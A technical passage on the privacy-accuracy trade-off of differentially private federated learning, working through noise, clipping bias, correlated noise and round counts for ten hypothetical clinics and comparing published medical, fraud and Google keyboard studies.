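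The $\rho$ for a group of $k$ records is $k^2$ times the $\rho$ for one record. A patient with three records therefore has a $\rho$ of 0.187 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.1, with $\delta$ still at $10^{-5}$.

### What 100 rounds cost the ten clinics

Suppose the model has 1,000 parameters and the clipping bounds $G$ (for a record's gradient) and $C$ (for a party's update) are both 1. The noise affects every parameter, so the noise vector is about $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 31.6, times as long as the noise on one parameter. The table assumes that a trusted server adds the noise. As before, the record-level figures are for protection against replacing a record, and the party-level figures are for protection against adding or removing a party.

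| Protected unit and weights | Sensitivity | Noise per parameter | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, proportional | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | 0.31 |
| Record, equal | 0.002 | 0.098 | 3.1 |
| Party, proportional | 0.55 | 27 | 852 |
| Party, equal | 0.1 | 4.9 | 155 |

The average gradient or update has a length of at most 1. With record-level DP and proportional weights, the noise is shorter than this limit, and training can work well. With equal weights, the noise is three times the limit.

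Party-level DP was already impractical for ten clinics in a single round, and over many rounds the noise almost completely obscures the update. It would take about 1,550 equally weighted parties to reduce the noise to the length of the longest possible update, and 5,000 to reduce it to 0.31 of that length, as in the first row. With ten clinics, even relaxing the guarantee to $\varepsilon=10$, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of 22,000, would leave the noise 18 times as long as the update.

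### Budgets for each parameter

Some early results looked much better because they measured privacy loss differently. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) had each party train for one pass over its own data and upload the changes to only some of its parameters. Without noise, parties that shared 10% of their parameters reached 99.14% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 93.16% for parties that trained alone.

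To add differential privacy, the researchers limited each parameter change to a fixed range and added Laplace noise. A party went through its parameters in random order and uploaded a change only if a noisy version of it exceeded a noisy threshold. Each upload used an equal part of the party's privacy budget for that pass, and they plotted accuracy against the budget per parameter.

Their digit network has 105,506 parameters, so a party that uploaded a tenth of them with a budget of 1 per parameter would use a total $\varepsilon$ of about 10,550 in a single pass. Jayaraman and colleagues criticise the method for this reason.

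Better privacy accounting helps only at the low end of the plotted budgets. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that a procedure with a pure $\varepsilon$ guarantee ($\delta=0$) satisfies $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$-zCDP. At the smallest budget plotted, 0.001 per parameter, a party that uploaded everything would have a total $\varepsilon$ of 106 by simple addition but only 1.6 by zCDP, with $\delta=10^{-5}$. Fifty passes would raise the zCDP total to about 14. At a budget of 1 per parameter, the total is in the thousands under both methods.

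Clipping the length of the whole gradient avoids the problem because one guarantee then covers all parameters. Shokri and Shmatikov suggested a similar limit as future work.

### How many rounds to train

More rounds bring the parameters closer to the minimum, but they also require more noise in each round. A simple loss shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the average loss is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$, with its minimum at $w^*$, and ignore the effect of clipping on the gradients. Each round multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$ and adds noise of size $\eta\sigma$ to each of the $d$ parameters. After $T$ rounds, the expected squared distance is

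$$E_T=q^TE_0+\frac{\eta^2d\sigma^2}{1-q}\,(1-q^T),\qquad q=(1-\eta\lambda)^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{T\Delta^2}{2\rho}.$$

The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks exponentially. The second is the effect of the noise, which grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The next table gives their sum for the ten clinics, with record-level DP at $\varepsilon=1$, 1,000 parameters, $\lambda=1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

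| Rounds | Optimisation error | Total, proportional weights | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.166 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.114 |
| 40 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.01 |

The clinics should stop after about 40 rounds if they use proportional weights and after about 17 if they use equal weights. With equal weights, 200 rounds would leave the model slightly worse than before training.

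Lowering the learning rate hardly changes the best result. Halving it halves the accumulated effect of a given amount of noise, but the clinics then need twice as many rounds, which doubles the noise variance.

Auddy and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for FedSGD with strongly convex losses. One of its terms shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and another grows in proportion to that number. In their simulations with Poisson and logistic regression, the error also fell at first and then rose.

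### Excess risk and its lower limit

The simple loss also gives the general rate. Let $x$ be the share of the initial squared distance that remains from optimisation, and $n$ the total number of records. With proportional weights, $\Delta=2G/n$, and $\rho$ is about $\varepsilon^2/(4\ln(1/\delta))$. Substituting these gives an excess risk of about

$$\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\,n^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(1/x).$$

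- $d$ appears because the noise affects every parameter.
- $n^2$ and $\varepsilon^2$ appear because the noise is proportional to $1/(n\varepsilon)$ and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the distance. Twice as many records therefore reduce the excess risk to a quarter.
- $G^2$ comes from the clipping bound, which sets the sensitivity.
- $1/\lambda$ appears because the same noise moves the parameters further when the loss is flatter.
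- The two logarithms reflect the strictness of $\delta$ and the number of rounds.

For the ten clinics after 40 rounds, this gives about 0.001 with proportional weights and about 0.1 with equal weights.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that any $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP method has an excess risk of at least order $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ on some strongly convex problem. Noisy gradient descent matches this up to logarithms and a factor for the curvature. (They sum the records' losses instead of averaging them, so their formula has $n$ in place of $n^2$.) In the hard cases, the loss is quadratic and its minimum is at the mean of the records, so a private method that found the minimum accurately would also reveal $d$ averages accurately, which is known to be impossible under differential privacy.

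If the loss is convex but may be flat near its minimum, the best rate is of order $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$, which falls more slowly as $n$ grows. A neural network's loss is not convex. Kang and colleagues extend their bound to non-convex losses whose gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, but a typical network's loss need not meet this condition either.

Applying the model to new patients adds another source of error, because the 10,000 records are only a sample. This sampling error falls as $1/n$, more slowly than the error from privacy noise, so with enough records it becomes the larger of the two. In the example with 40 rounds, noise still adds much more error, contributing 0.0020 to the squared distance while sampling error contributes at most 0.0001. An estimate that leaves out constants puts the two equal when $n$ is about $d\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$,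 or 11,500 here, which is far too low for this example.

### When the parties trust no server

If each party must protect its own uploads, the rate becomes

$$\frac{m\,d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for $m$ parties of equal size, leaving out logarithms. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, proved both that noisy FedSGD achieves this for strongly convex losses and that a broad class of algorithms cannot beat it when all the data come from one population. The penalty is a factor of $m$, which agrees with the extra $\sqrt m$ in the noise that the previous section derived.

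The proof of the lower bound takes any algorithm in this class and randomly shuffles the parties' datasets in every round. Shuffling hides which party holds a record, which strengthens the guarantee for the pooled data from $\varepsilon$ to roughly $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$. The known limit for pooled data then applies with the smaller $\varepsilon$, which gives the factor of $m$. Since every party's data come from the same population, shuffling does not change the expected loss, so the limit also holds for the original algorithm.

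The penalty does not apply to parties that use secure aggregation and add noise jointly. Lowy and Razaviyayn instead remove it by having a trusted intermediary shuffle the parties' messages before the server sees them.

When the parties' data differ, the paper's best algorithm for smooth, strongly convex losses loses a further factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible curvature to the smallest. The paper leaves open whether this factor is necessary.

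These rates assume equal sizes, but Auddy and colleagues also cover unequal ones. In their bound for FedSGD, the best weight for party $k$ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{a}{n_k}+\frac{b}{n_k^2}\right)^{-1},$$

where $a$ measures the variation among records and $b$ the privacy noise. A party with many records gets a weight proportional to $n_k$, while one dominated by noise gets a weight proportional to $n_k^2$. In the example with 40 rounds, the two terms would be equal for a clinic with about 200,000 records, so all ten clinics are deep in the second range.

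This makes the consortium much less useful to its largest member. Under the best weights, the other nine clinics reduce the variance of the noise by only 7% compared with the largest clinic training alone. If all ten add noise jointly under secure aggregation, the variance falls by 70%. Separate noise does give stronger protection than the clinics asked for against outsiders, who see only the averages. With proportional weights, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 against the server becomes about 0.31 against outsiders.

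### Local steps with noise

Parties can add noise at every local step. This repairs the gap in Kang and colleagues' sensitivity argument, because each later gradient depends on the earlier ones only through parameters that already contain noise. But every local step then uses some of the privacy budget. With $R$ rounds of $K$ full-batch steps, the required noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{RK}$, so ten local steps in each of 100 rounds would need noise of 155 times the sensitivity, compared with 49 times for one step per round.

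Auddy and colleagues bound the error of this private form of FedAvg and find an extra bias. Because the curvature of the loss varies, noise at a party can shift its parameters in a consistent direction, and averaging doesn't remove this shift. The noise term in their bound on the bias is proportional to $\sum_k 1/n_k$. For the ten clinics, this sum is 2.5 times as large as for an equal split. The error bound squares the bias, so the unequal sizes make this term's contribution to the error bound about six times as large.

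They propose two remedies that keep communication low.

- **FedHybrid** starts with one round of FedAvg and continues with FedSGD from the result. Because training starts closer to the minimum, the number of FedSGD rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties, not of the number of records.
- **FedNewton** follows one round of FedAvg with one Newton step at each party, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump close to the minimum. It needs two rounds in total.

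Both match the best possible rate up to logarithms, but FedNewton does so only when there are few enough parties. Ignoring constants and some further conditions, the limit is $(n/d)^{2/3}$ parties for FedNewton, while FedAvg needs at most about $(n/d)^{1/2}$ to come close to FedSGD. For 10,000 records and a regression with 20 parameters, these limits are about 63 and 22, so ten clinics are within both. With 1,000 parameters, the limits fall to about 5 and 3.

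Lowy and Razaviyayn's experiments also favour FedSGD when the parties' data differ. They divided an obesity dataset among seven parties so that each held only one category. Noisy FedSGD on small batches outperformed noisy FedAvg by 10–30% at every privacy level they tested.

### The bias from clipping

Noise is random, so its effects partly cancel over the rounds, but clipping can introduce an error that stays the same in every round. In the one-parameter model, the largest clinic's own minimum is at 1, the middle eight clinics' minima are at 0, and the smallest clinic's is at −8. Suppose the records within each clinic are identical and the clinics clip every gradient to a length of 1. Near the shared minimum, only the smallest clinic's gradient is longer than 1, and clipping shortens it to 1.

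With equal weights, training then converges to 0 instead of −0.7. With proportional weights, it converges to 0.55 instead of 0.47. Clipping has removed most of the influence of the clinic whose patients differ most. More rounds would not remove this bias. Raising the clipping bound to 10 would, but it would also multiply the noise by ten.

If all parties' losses had the same minimum, their average gradients would shrink to zero together, and clipping their updates would cause no bias near the end of training. When their data differ, each party's gradient remains large at the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients cancel when averaged. Clipping some of them more than others stops them from cancelling and biases the result. The same problem can arise within a party if a few records have very large gradients in one direction.

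Clipping whole updates shortens them more when local training is longer, because updates grow with the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and one local pass from $w=2$, the largest clinic's update has length 0.67, and the other clinics' updates have length about 0.2. A bound of 0.2 would cut the largest clinic's update by 70% and leave the rest almost unchanged. This would partly offset the extra influence the largest clinic gains from its 110 steps, but only by accident, and a different bound or learning rate would change the result.

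Many convergence proofs leave out this bias by omitting clipping or assuming that the clipping bound is never reached, as *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) notes. Auddy and colleagues, for example, let the clipping bound grow with $\sqrt d$, so that clipping should rarely matter, but this requires more noise. The 2026 paper on submanifolds instead includes two clipping terms in its error bound. One is a floor that remains however long training lasts, and the other measures how much the bias differs between parties. The error bound covers any number of local steps and participating parties, but the method is for models whose parameters must satisfy certain geometric constraints.

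Error feedback can reduce the bias. Each party keeps a running estimate of its gradient, clips the difference between the true gradient and the estimate, and adds the clipped difference to the estimate. If the smallest clinic's gradient stayed at 10 and the bound were 1, the estimate would reach 10 after ten rounds, and clipping would have no further effect. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) explains that error feedback ensures convergence in distributed training without privacy noise. It also argues that earlier guarantees for private training rest on assumptions that often fail when parties' data differ. Privacy noise makes error feedback harder because the server adds up the noise along with the differences.

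### Choosing the clipping bound

For a fixed privacy guarantee, lowering the clipping bound reduces the noise required but increases the bias. If the amount of noise is fixed instead, raising the bound weakens privacy. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) studies such a case, in which parties send updates by radio and interference on the channel supplies the noise.

The best clipping bound also changes during training, because gradients usually shrink, so adaptive clipping adjusts the bound from round to round. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the server sets the bound from statistics of past updates. This method, combined with a rule that gives less influence to unreliable updates, improved accuracy and stability on three image datasets.

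Statistics taken from the raw updates would reveal information too, so the server has to protect them. For record-level DP, this adds little to $\rho$. Suppose the ten clinics count how many records exceed the current bound in each round, and raise or lower the bound to keep that share near one half. Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1, so noise of 490 records, or 4.9% of the total, would increase $\rho$ by only 1%. For party-level DP, the count would be between 0 and 10, so the same noise would make it useless.

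### Sampling records or parties

Privacy improves if each round uses a random sample and the observer doesn't know which records are in it. Suppose a record enters the sample with probability $q$, and the procedure on the sample has a pure guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record. Because the record has no effect with probability $1-q$, the bound on the ratio of output probabilities with and without it falls from $e^\varepsilon$ to $1+q(e^\varepsilon-1)$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $q=0.01$, this reduces $\varepsilon$ to about 0.017.

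Sampling does little to reduce the noise in the average. When the average covers only a tenth of the records, each record counts for ten times as much, so the sensitivity is ten times as high. Sampling also lowers the required ratio of noise to sensitivity by roughly a factor of ten, so the noise stays about the same as with all the records. The clinics would mainly save computing time. With very small samples, the ratio can't fall enough to offset the higher sensitivity, and the noise becomes larger than in full-batch training.

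Saving computation can still matter a great deal. Bassily and colleagues sample one record per step, which lets them take $n^2$ steps with little extra privacy loss. For 10,000 records, that is 100 million steps, each requiring about 1/10,000 of the computation of a full gradient.

A clinic can sample its own records secretly, as in Lowy and Razaviyayn's algorithms. Sampling whole parties is harder to hide. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload encrypted data to a TEE, but the operator can still see which uploads each round uses, so Google claims no privacy gain from sampling there. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and choose a secret subset.

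### Noise that cancels between rounds

Parties can also reduce the damage from noise without secret sampling. In plain gradient descent, the parameters after each round equal the starting parameters minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. The noise therefore affects the parameters through this running sum, and noise added in later rounds can cancel some of the noise added earlier.

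Suppose there are two rounds, and each record takes part in only one of them and can change that round's sum by at most 1. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent random numbers. The server releases

$$g_1+z_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_2+z_2-\tfrac12z_1.$$

After two rounds, the noise in the running sum is $\tfrac12z_1+z_2$, and its variance is 1.25 times that of a single draw rather than twice.

This weakens the protection of the first round. An observer can add half of the first release to the second, which cancels $z_1$ and leaves $\tfrac12g_1+g_2+z_2$. A record from the first round appears twice, once with weight 1 and once with weight $\tfrac12$, so its total effect has length $\sqrt{1+\tfrac14}$, or 1.12. To compensate, the server must make all the noise 12% larger. The variance in the running sum is then 1.25 after the first round instead of 1, and 1.56 after the second instead of 2, so the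 final model has 22% less noise variance for the same guarantee.

Matrix factorisation extends this to many rounds. Let $A$ be the matrix that turns separate gradients into running sums, and write it as a product $BC$. In the example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The server adds independent noise to $C$ times the gradients and multiplies the result by $B$. The columns of $C$ determine the sensitivity, and $B$ determines how much noise reaches the running sums. Over 100 rounds, adding independent noise in each round gives the final sum noise with 10 times the standard deviation of one round's noise. Extending the same pattern to 100 rounds reduces this to about 2.5 times, if each record takes part only once. DP-FTRL is a family of training methods that use such noise. It is named after "follow the regularised leader",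 an older algorithm that chooses parameters from the sum of all past gradients.

The gain depends on how often each unit takes part and how far apart its rounds are. Daly and colleagues report that a keyboard model trained for 5,000 rounds with party-level DP and a $\rho$ of 0.232 needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 when a phone could take part up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. It needed only 5.16 when the system limited each phone to three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Daly and colleagues also note that extending a run can suddenly require more noise if it lets some phones take part one more time.

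The ten clinics would gain nothing from correlated noise if they used every record in every round. In the two-round example, a record could then affect both gradients, and its effect on the two releases would have length $\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2}$, or 1.80, compared with 1.41 for independent noise. After the server increased the noise to match, the variance in the final sum would be 4.06 with correlated noise and 4 with independent noise.

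The clinics could instead divide their records into ten parts and use one part per round, so that each record took part in 10 of 100 rounds. With independent noise, this would make the noise in each average 3.2 times as large as in full-batch training. By a rough calculation, a noise pattern spanning ten rounds would reduce the noise in the final sum by a factor of 2.5, but it would still be about a quarter larger than in full-batch training. Computing a gradient over 10,000 records takes little time for a small model, so the clinics would do better to use all their records in every round, with independent noise.

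## How much accuracy protection costs in experiments and in use

Averaging parameters by itself reduces accuracy only slightly. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a systematic review of hospital studies, found a combined AUC of 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for models trained on pooled records. Secure aggregation adds only a small rounding error. Most of the accuracy lost in a well-protected run therefore comes from the clipping and noise used in differential privacy.

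To measure that loss, researchers need to compare four models: one that a party trains alone, one trained on the pooled records, one trained by averaging, and one trained by averaging with DP. They also need to report the protected unit, ε and δ, but *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), another review, found that federated studies often omit key DP parameters.

### Results from a few organisations

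Most of these figures come from three recent studies. All three use record-level DP with $\delta=10^{-5}$, and each party clips gradients and adds noise at every local step.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), Roth, Tickoo and colleagues simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each, about 0.5% of them fraudulent. The fraud was of four types, and no bank's training data included all four. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the fraud and raises few false alarms.

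Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, used real admissions to a large American hospital to predict which patients would die there. The parties were five care units with 11,167 to 374,252 admissions each. The study reports both AUC and average precision, which is higher when the patients who died are near the top of the model's risk ranking. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.02.

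In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) trained a model that uses questionnaire answers to predict who will test positive for HIV. The data came from a survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities, with 59 to 127 training records per city.

| Study | Measure | Alone | Pooled | Averaged | Averaged with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, 5 parties | F1 | 0.643 | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.879 (ε = 10), 0.791 (ε = 1) |
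| Tertulino, 5 parties | AUC | – | 0.929 | 0.898 | 0.896 (ε = 1.2 to 9.1) |
| Tertulino, 5 parties | Average precision | – | 0.312 | 0.255 | 0.215 (ε = 1.2 to 9.1) |
| Rahman and colleagues, 13 parties | AUC | 0.565 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.629 (ε = 22), 0.553 (ε = 8), 0.524 (ε = 4) |

In the fraud study, differential privacy lowered F1 by 0.041 at ε = 10 and by 0.129 at ε = 1. The averaged models trained for 100 rounds, but the figures for training alone and on pooled data come from 20 rounds. Plain averaging had reached an F1 of 0.903 by that point.

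Tertulino's results look better than they are because the stated ε protects a training row, not a patient. Deaths were rare, so all but one party first created synthetic death records by interpolating between real ones. At the largest party, roughly 6,000 real deaths became about 250,000 training rows. One patient's record could therefore influence dozens of rows, so that patient's protection is far weaker than ε = 1.2 suggests.

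In the HIV study, the shared model kept its accuracy at ε = 22 but did little better than guessing at 4. A guarantee of 22 is practically worthless. Rahman and colleagues give a limit on how well membership inference can work, measured as the share of members it detects minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The limit is about

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon-1}{e^\varepsilon+1},$$

which is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.96 at 4 and 0.9993 at 8. By this measure, even the budgets of 8 and 10 in the table rule out almost nothing, although real attacks may do much worse than the limit.

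The HIV study also shows that poor tuning can be mistaken for accuracy lost to privacy protection. In an earlier version, the private models scored about 0.53, and the researchers blamed the noise. But the same training with clipping and no noise scored 0.534. After they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, clipping alone gave 0.651, and adding noise at ε = 93 gave 0.650. Those private models did slightly better than the tuned model without DP, an improvement Rahman and colleagues attribute to clipping.

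The pooled figure of 0.601 is for the same neural network. A plain logistic regression on the pooled records reached 0.692, so the choice of model mattered more here than whether the cities pooled their data.

### Small parties and rare cases

With the same noise multiplier, a small party gets a weaker privacy guarantee than a large one because each of its records is more likely to be in the small random batch used at each training step. In Tertulino's experiment, ε was 1.19 at the largest party and 9.12 at the one with the fewest training rows. With a noise multiplier of 0.8 and other settings fixed, Rahman and colleagues calculated an ε of 93 for a party with 59 records, 20 for one with 1,000, and 5.2 for one with 10,000. They needed a noise multiplier of about 4.4 to lower ε to 8 at the smallest city. All cities used the same multiplier, so the other 12 added more noise than their own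 records required.

Predictions of rare outcomes can get worse even when AUC hardly changes. In Tertulino's study, AUC was only 0.001 lower with DP, but average precision was 16% lower. With each model's alarm threshold set on separate validation data, the model without DP flagged about 40 of every 1,000 admissions and caught 44% of the deaths. The model with DP flagged about 96 and caught 67%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 22% to 14%. These figures come from one run with DP and one without, so part of the difference may be chance.

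Noise can also make the results unpredictable. At ε = 8, Rahman and colleagues trained the same model five times with different random numbers. One run found 12% of the HIV-positive men in the test data and another found 73%.

Little direct evidence exists on whether DP reduces accuracy more for small parties. Rahman and colleagues compared results by city, with and without DP (at ε = 93), but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty because each city had only 4 to 35 positive cases in the test data. Tertulino reports each party's accuracy only for training without DP. In those results, two care units with about 11,200 admissions each had AUCs of 0.900 and 0.809, so size alone did not determine how well the shared model performed for each unit.

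### Whether joining still beats training alone

A party that trains alone and keeps its model to itself doesn't need to add noise. Joining therefore gives it a more accurate model only if the other parties' records improve accuracy by more than the noise reduces it.

Small parties can gain the most accuracy from sharing. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared shared and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients in total, without differential privacy. Sharing raised the AUC by an average of 0.060 for neural networks but only 0.002 for logistic regression. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

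Even at ε = 1, the shared model in the fraud study had an F1 0.148 higher than that of the banks' own models. The setup favoured the shared model, because the researchers tested each bank's own model on types of fraud it had never seen. The synthetic fraud also followed simple rules, such as a large payment from an account only minutes or hours old. Banks that already see every type of fraud would gain less from joining.

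In the HIV study, cities stopped benefiting from joining somewhere between ε = 22 and ε = 8. At ε = 8, the shared model's AUC was 0.012 below that of the cities' own models (95% interval −0.031 to +0.006), so the cities would have given up some privacy for no measurable gain.

In these studies, each party adds all the noise that its own records need, which reduces accuracy more than adding noise jointly would at the same level of privacy. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) found that an analysis needed a larger ε when each site added noise to its own partial results than when the data were pooled. With secure aggregation, the required ε was indistinguishable from the pooled case for any number of sites. The 13 cities might have done better by adding noise jointly, but they would have had to replace their local training with one step per round.

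The federated evidence for images is weaker. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* divided a single dataset among simulated hospitals and ran each experiment once. According to its limitations section, differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

### Google's keyboard models

Party-level DP failed in the small groups that Melis and colleagues tested, but phones can use it. Google researchers described federated training on Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, for next-word prediction in 2018 and for emoji suggestions in 2019. By 2023, Google was training keyboard models with DP-FTRL, whose noise partly cancels between rounds. Each phone computed its own updates and could take part only once in a set period, such as six days.

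This system depended on which phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. In a 38-day run for a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

Daly and colleagues announced a replacement on 2 October 2026. Each phone now encrypts and uploads its training examples instead of computing gradients, and the training runs on Google's servers inside TEEs. Every upload carries a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the policies and programs in a log, so outsiders can inspect the code that clips the updates and adds the noise. Each phone checks the log before it uploads anything.

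Daly and colleagues' system also allows training to restart after a crash only from a point at or after the latest published result. If an operator could restart from any earlier point, the program might release the same round twice with different noise, and averaging the two releases would remove some of that noise.

Daly and colleagues define federated learning more broadly than usual, by whether parties control which computations can use their data. Under the usual description, records never leave the party.

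#### Why spacing out participation helps

There must be enough noise to protect the phone that takes part most often. The previous section's example was an English keyboard model. In the old system, its 5,000 rounds took about seven weeks, so a phone that returned every six days could take part eight times.

In the new system, all the uploads arrive before training begins, so the program can use every phone once before it uses any phone again. One pass through 11.8 million uploads, at 6,500 per round, takes about 1,820 rounds, so a run of 5,000 rounds uses each phone at most three times, with a full pass between uses.

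Reducing each phone's contributions from eight to three and spacing them more widely cut the noise needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 1.85. If the privacy loss grew in proportion to the number of contributions, the drop from eight to three would account for a factor of $\sqrt{8/3}$, or 1.63. The rest presumably comes from the wider spacing, which leaves less overlap between the effects of a phone's contributions.

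#### The live test

Daly and colleagues then tested English models from the new system on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best of these models had a zCDP budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change significantly. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The table converts both budgets with the standard formula from the previous section.

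| Model | zCDP (ρ) | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use | 0.641 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| New system | 0.215 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The last column suits phones better because, with more than ten million of them, a δ of one in 100,000 would allow the guarantee to fail for over 100. The middle column uses the same δ as the studies of organisations, but its guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, not just one record.

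ρ fell to a third, while ε fell by less than half, to 4.7. That still sounds like weak protection, but for Gaussian noise ρ gives a more exact limit than ε. If an observer knows everything else about the training data and starts with even odds on whether a particular phone took part, they could guess correctly at most 71% of the time with the old budget and 63% with the new one.

The test shows that Google could strengthen the privacy guarantee without making the keyboard noticeably worse than it was with the previous private model. The wider range of phones in the training data may have contributed to this result. The test does not measure the full loss of accuracy from DP, because it had no arm without DP.

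Google has so far used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Larger models may need GPUs inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines. Users also have to trust the AMD and Intel chips, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. A breach would be more serious than in the old system, because an attacker could obtain what people typed instead of masked updates.

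Party-level DP works here mainly because there are so many phones. The English model's noise multiplier of 5.16, divided by 6,500 phones, adds noise of about 0.0008 times the clipping bound to each parameter of the average. At a similar ρ over 100 rounds, the ten equally weighted clinics would need noise of about 1.5 times the bound, nearly 2,000 times as much.

### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Starting from a pretrained model

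A model that already recognises useful patterns has less to learn from noisy gradients. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained on each dataset separately, without averaging between parties, and protected individual X-rays. The table gives the average AUC over the datasets.

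| Starting point | Without DP | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Other chest X-rays, with DP | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| Other chest X-rays, without DP | 0.871 | 0.821 |

Without DP, the four pretrained models are within 0.03 of one another in accuracy. At ε ≤ 1, the gap between the best and worst is 0.15. A consortium that chose its starting model by accuracy without DP could therefore easily underestimate how much the choice matters with DP.

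Pretraining on other chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs helped most on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. With pretraining on photographs, DP lowered the AUC on this dataset from 0.885 to 0.594, compared with drops of 0.13 to 0.17 on the four larger datasets. With pretraining on chest X-rays, DP lowered the smallest dataset's AUC only from 0.943 to 0.905. Under DP, pretraining on chest X-rays also gave the best results for the demographic group on which the model performed worst.

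Pretraining on X-rays gives the best starting point, but those X-rays also come from patients, and the privacy guarantee does not cover them. Pretraining with DP would protect them too. At ε ≤ 1, this lowers the AUC by another 0.05, but the AUC is still higher than with pretraining on either kind of everyday image.

#### Training fewer parameters

A party can also freeze most of a pretrained model and train only a small final layer, so that the noise affects fewer parameters. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, did this with 96 parties and party-level DP at ε = 0.99, training 66 parameters for ten rounds. With DP, accuracy fell from 0.972 to 0.829 on images and from 0.938 to 0.758 on news texts. When they trained a network of about 500,000 parameters from scratch, its accuracy stayed at chance.

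The privacy guarantee assumes an observer who sees only sums over regional groups of parties. When the groups were very unequal, giving every party the same noise lowered image accuracy to 0.695, because the noise had to be high enough to protect the most exposed party. Matching the noise to each group's exposure raised accuracy to 0.843. With uniform noise, increasing the trained parameters from 66 to 258 lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points in the two unequal settings.

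A model with fewer parameters does not always lose less accuracy to noise. At ε = 22, Rahman and colleagues got an AUC of 0.631 from a logistic regression with 52 parameters and 0.629 from their network with 9,857. With clipping alone, the two models had scored 0.672 and 0.651, so the noise lowered the logistic regression's AUC more.

#### Using more records or larger rounds

Larger parties can give the same guarantee with less noise. When Rahman and colleagues regrouped the 13 cities into two parties and kept the noise multiplier at 0.8, the worst ε fell from 93 to 25.5. But the AUC also fell, from 0.648 to 0.611, and cities would have to pool their records to form such groups.

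For phones, Daly and colleagues found that with the same total number of contributions, larger rounds give a better signal-to-noise ratio than more rounds. The benefit is limited because doubling the size of a round does not halve the number of rounds a model needs. A run should also end just before some phones would have to take part one more time, which in the English example would be after about 5,470 rounds.

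### Estimating the cost of a planned run

For record-level DP, the ten clinics can start with the squared distance between the trained parameters and the best ones, given by the simple loss from the previous section, and add the sampling error. With a clipping bound of 1, the sampling error is at most $1/n$ for a model trained on $n$ records. Training alone therefore gives an error of at most 0.00018 for the largest clinic, 0.0018 for each of the middle eight, and 0.01 for the smallest.

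The next table compares these figures with the shared model's error at $\delta=10^{-5}$, using proportional weights, one full-batch step per round, and the best number of rounds for each plan.

| Plan | Rounds | Shared model's error | Clinics that gain by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 parameters, ε = 1, joint noise | 40 | 0.0023 | The smallest |
| 1,000 parameters, ε = 2, joint noise | 46 | 0.0008 | The smallest and the middle eight |
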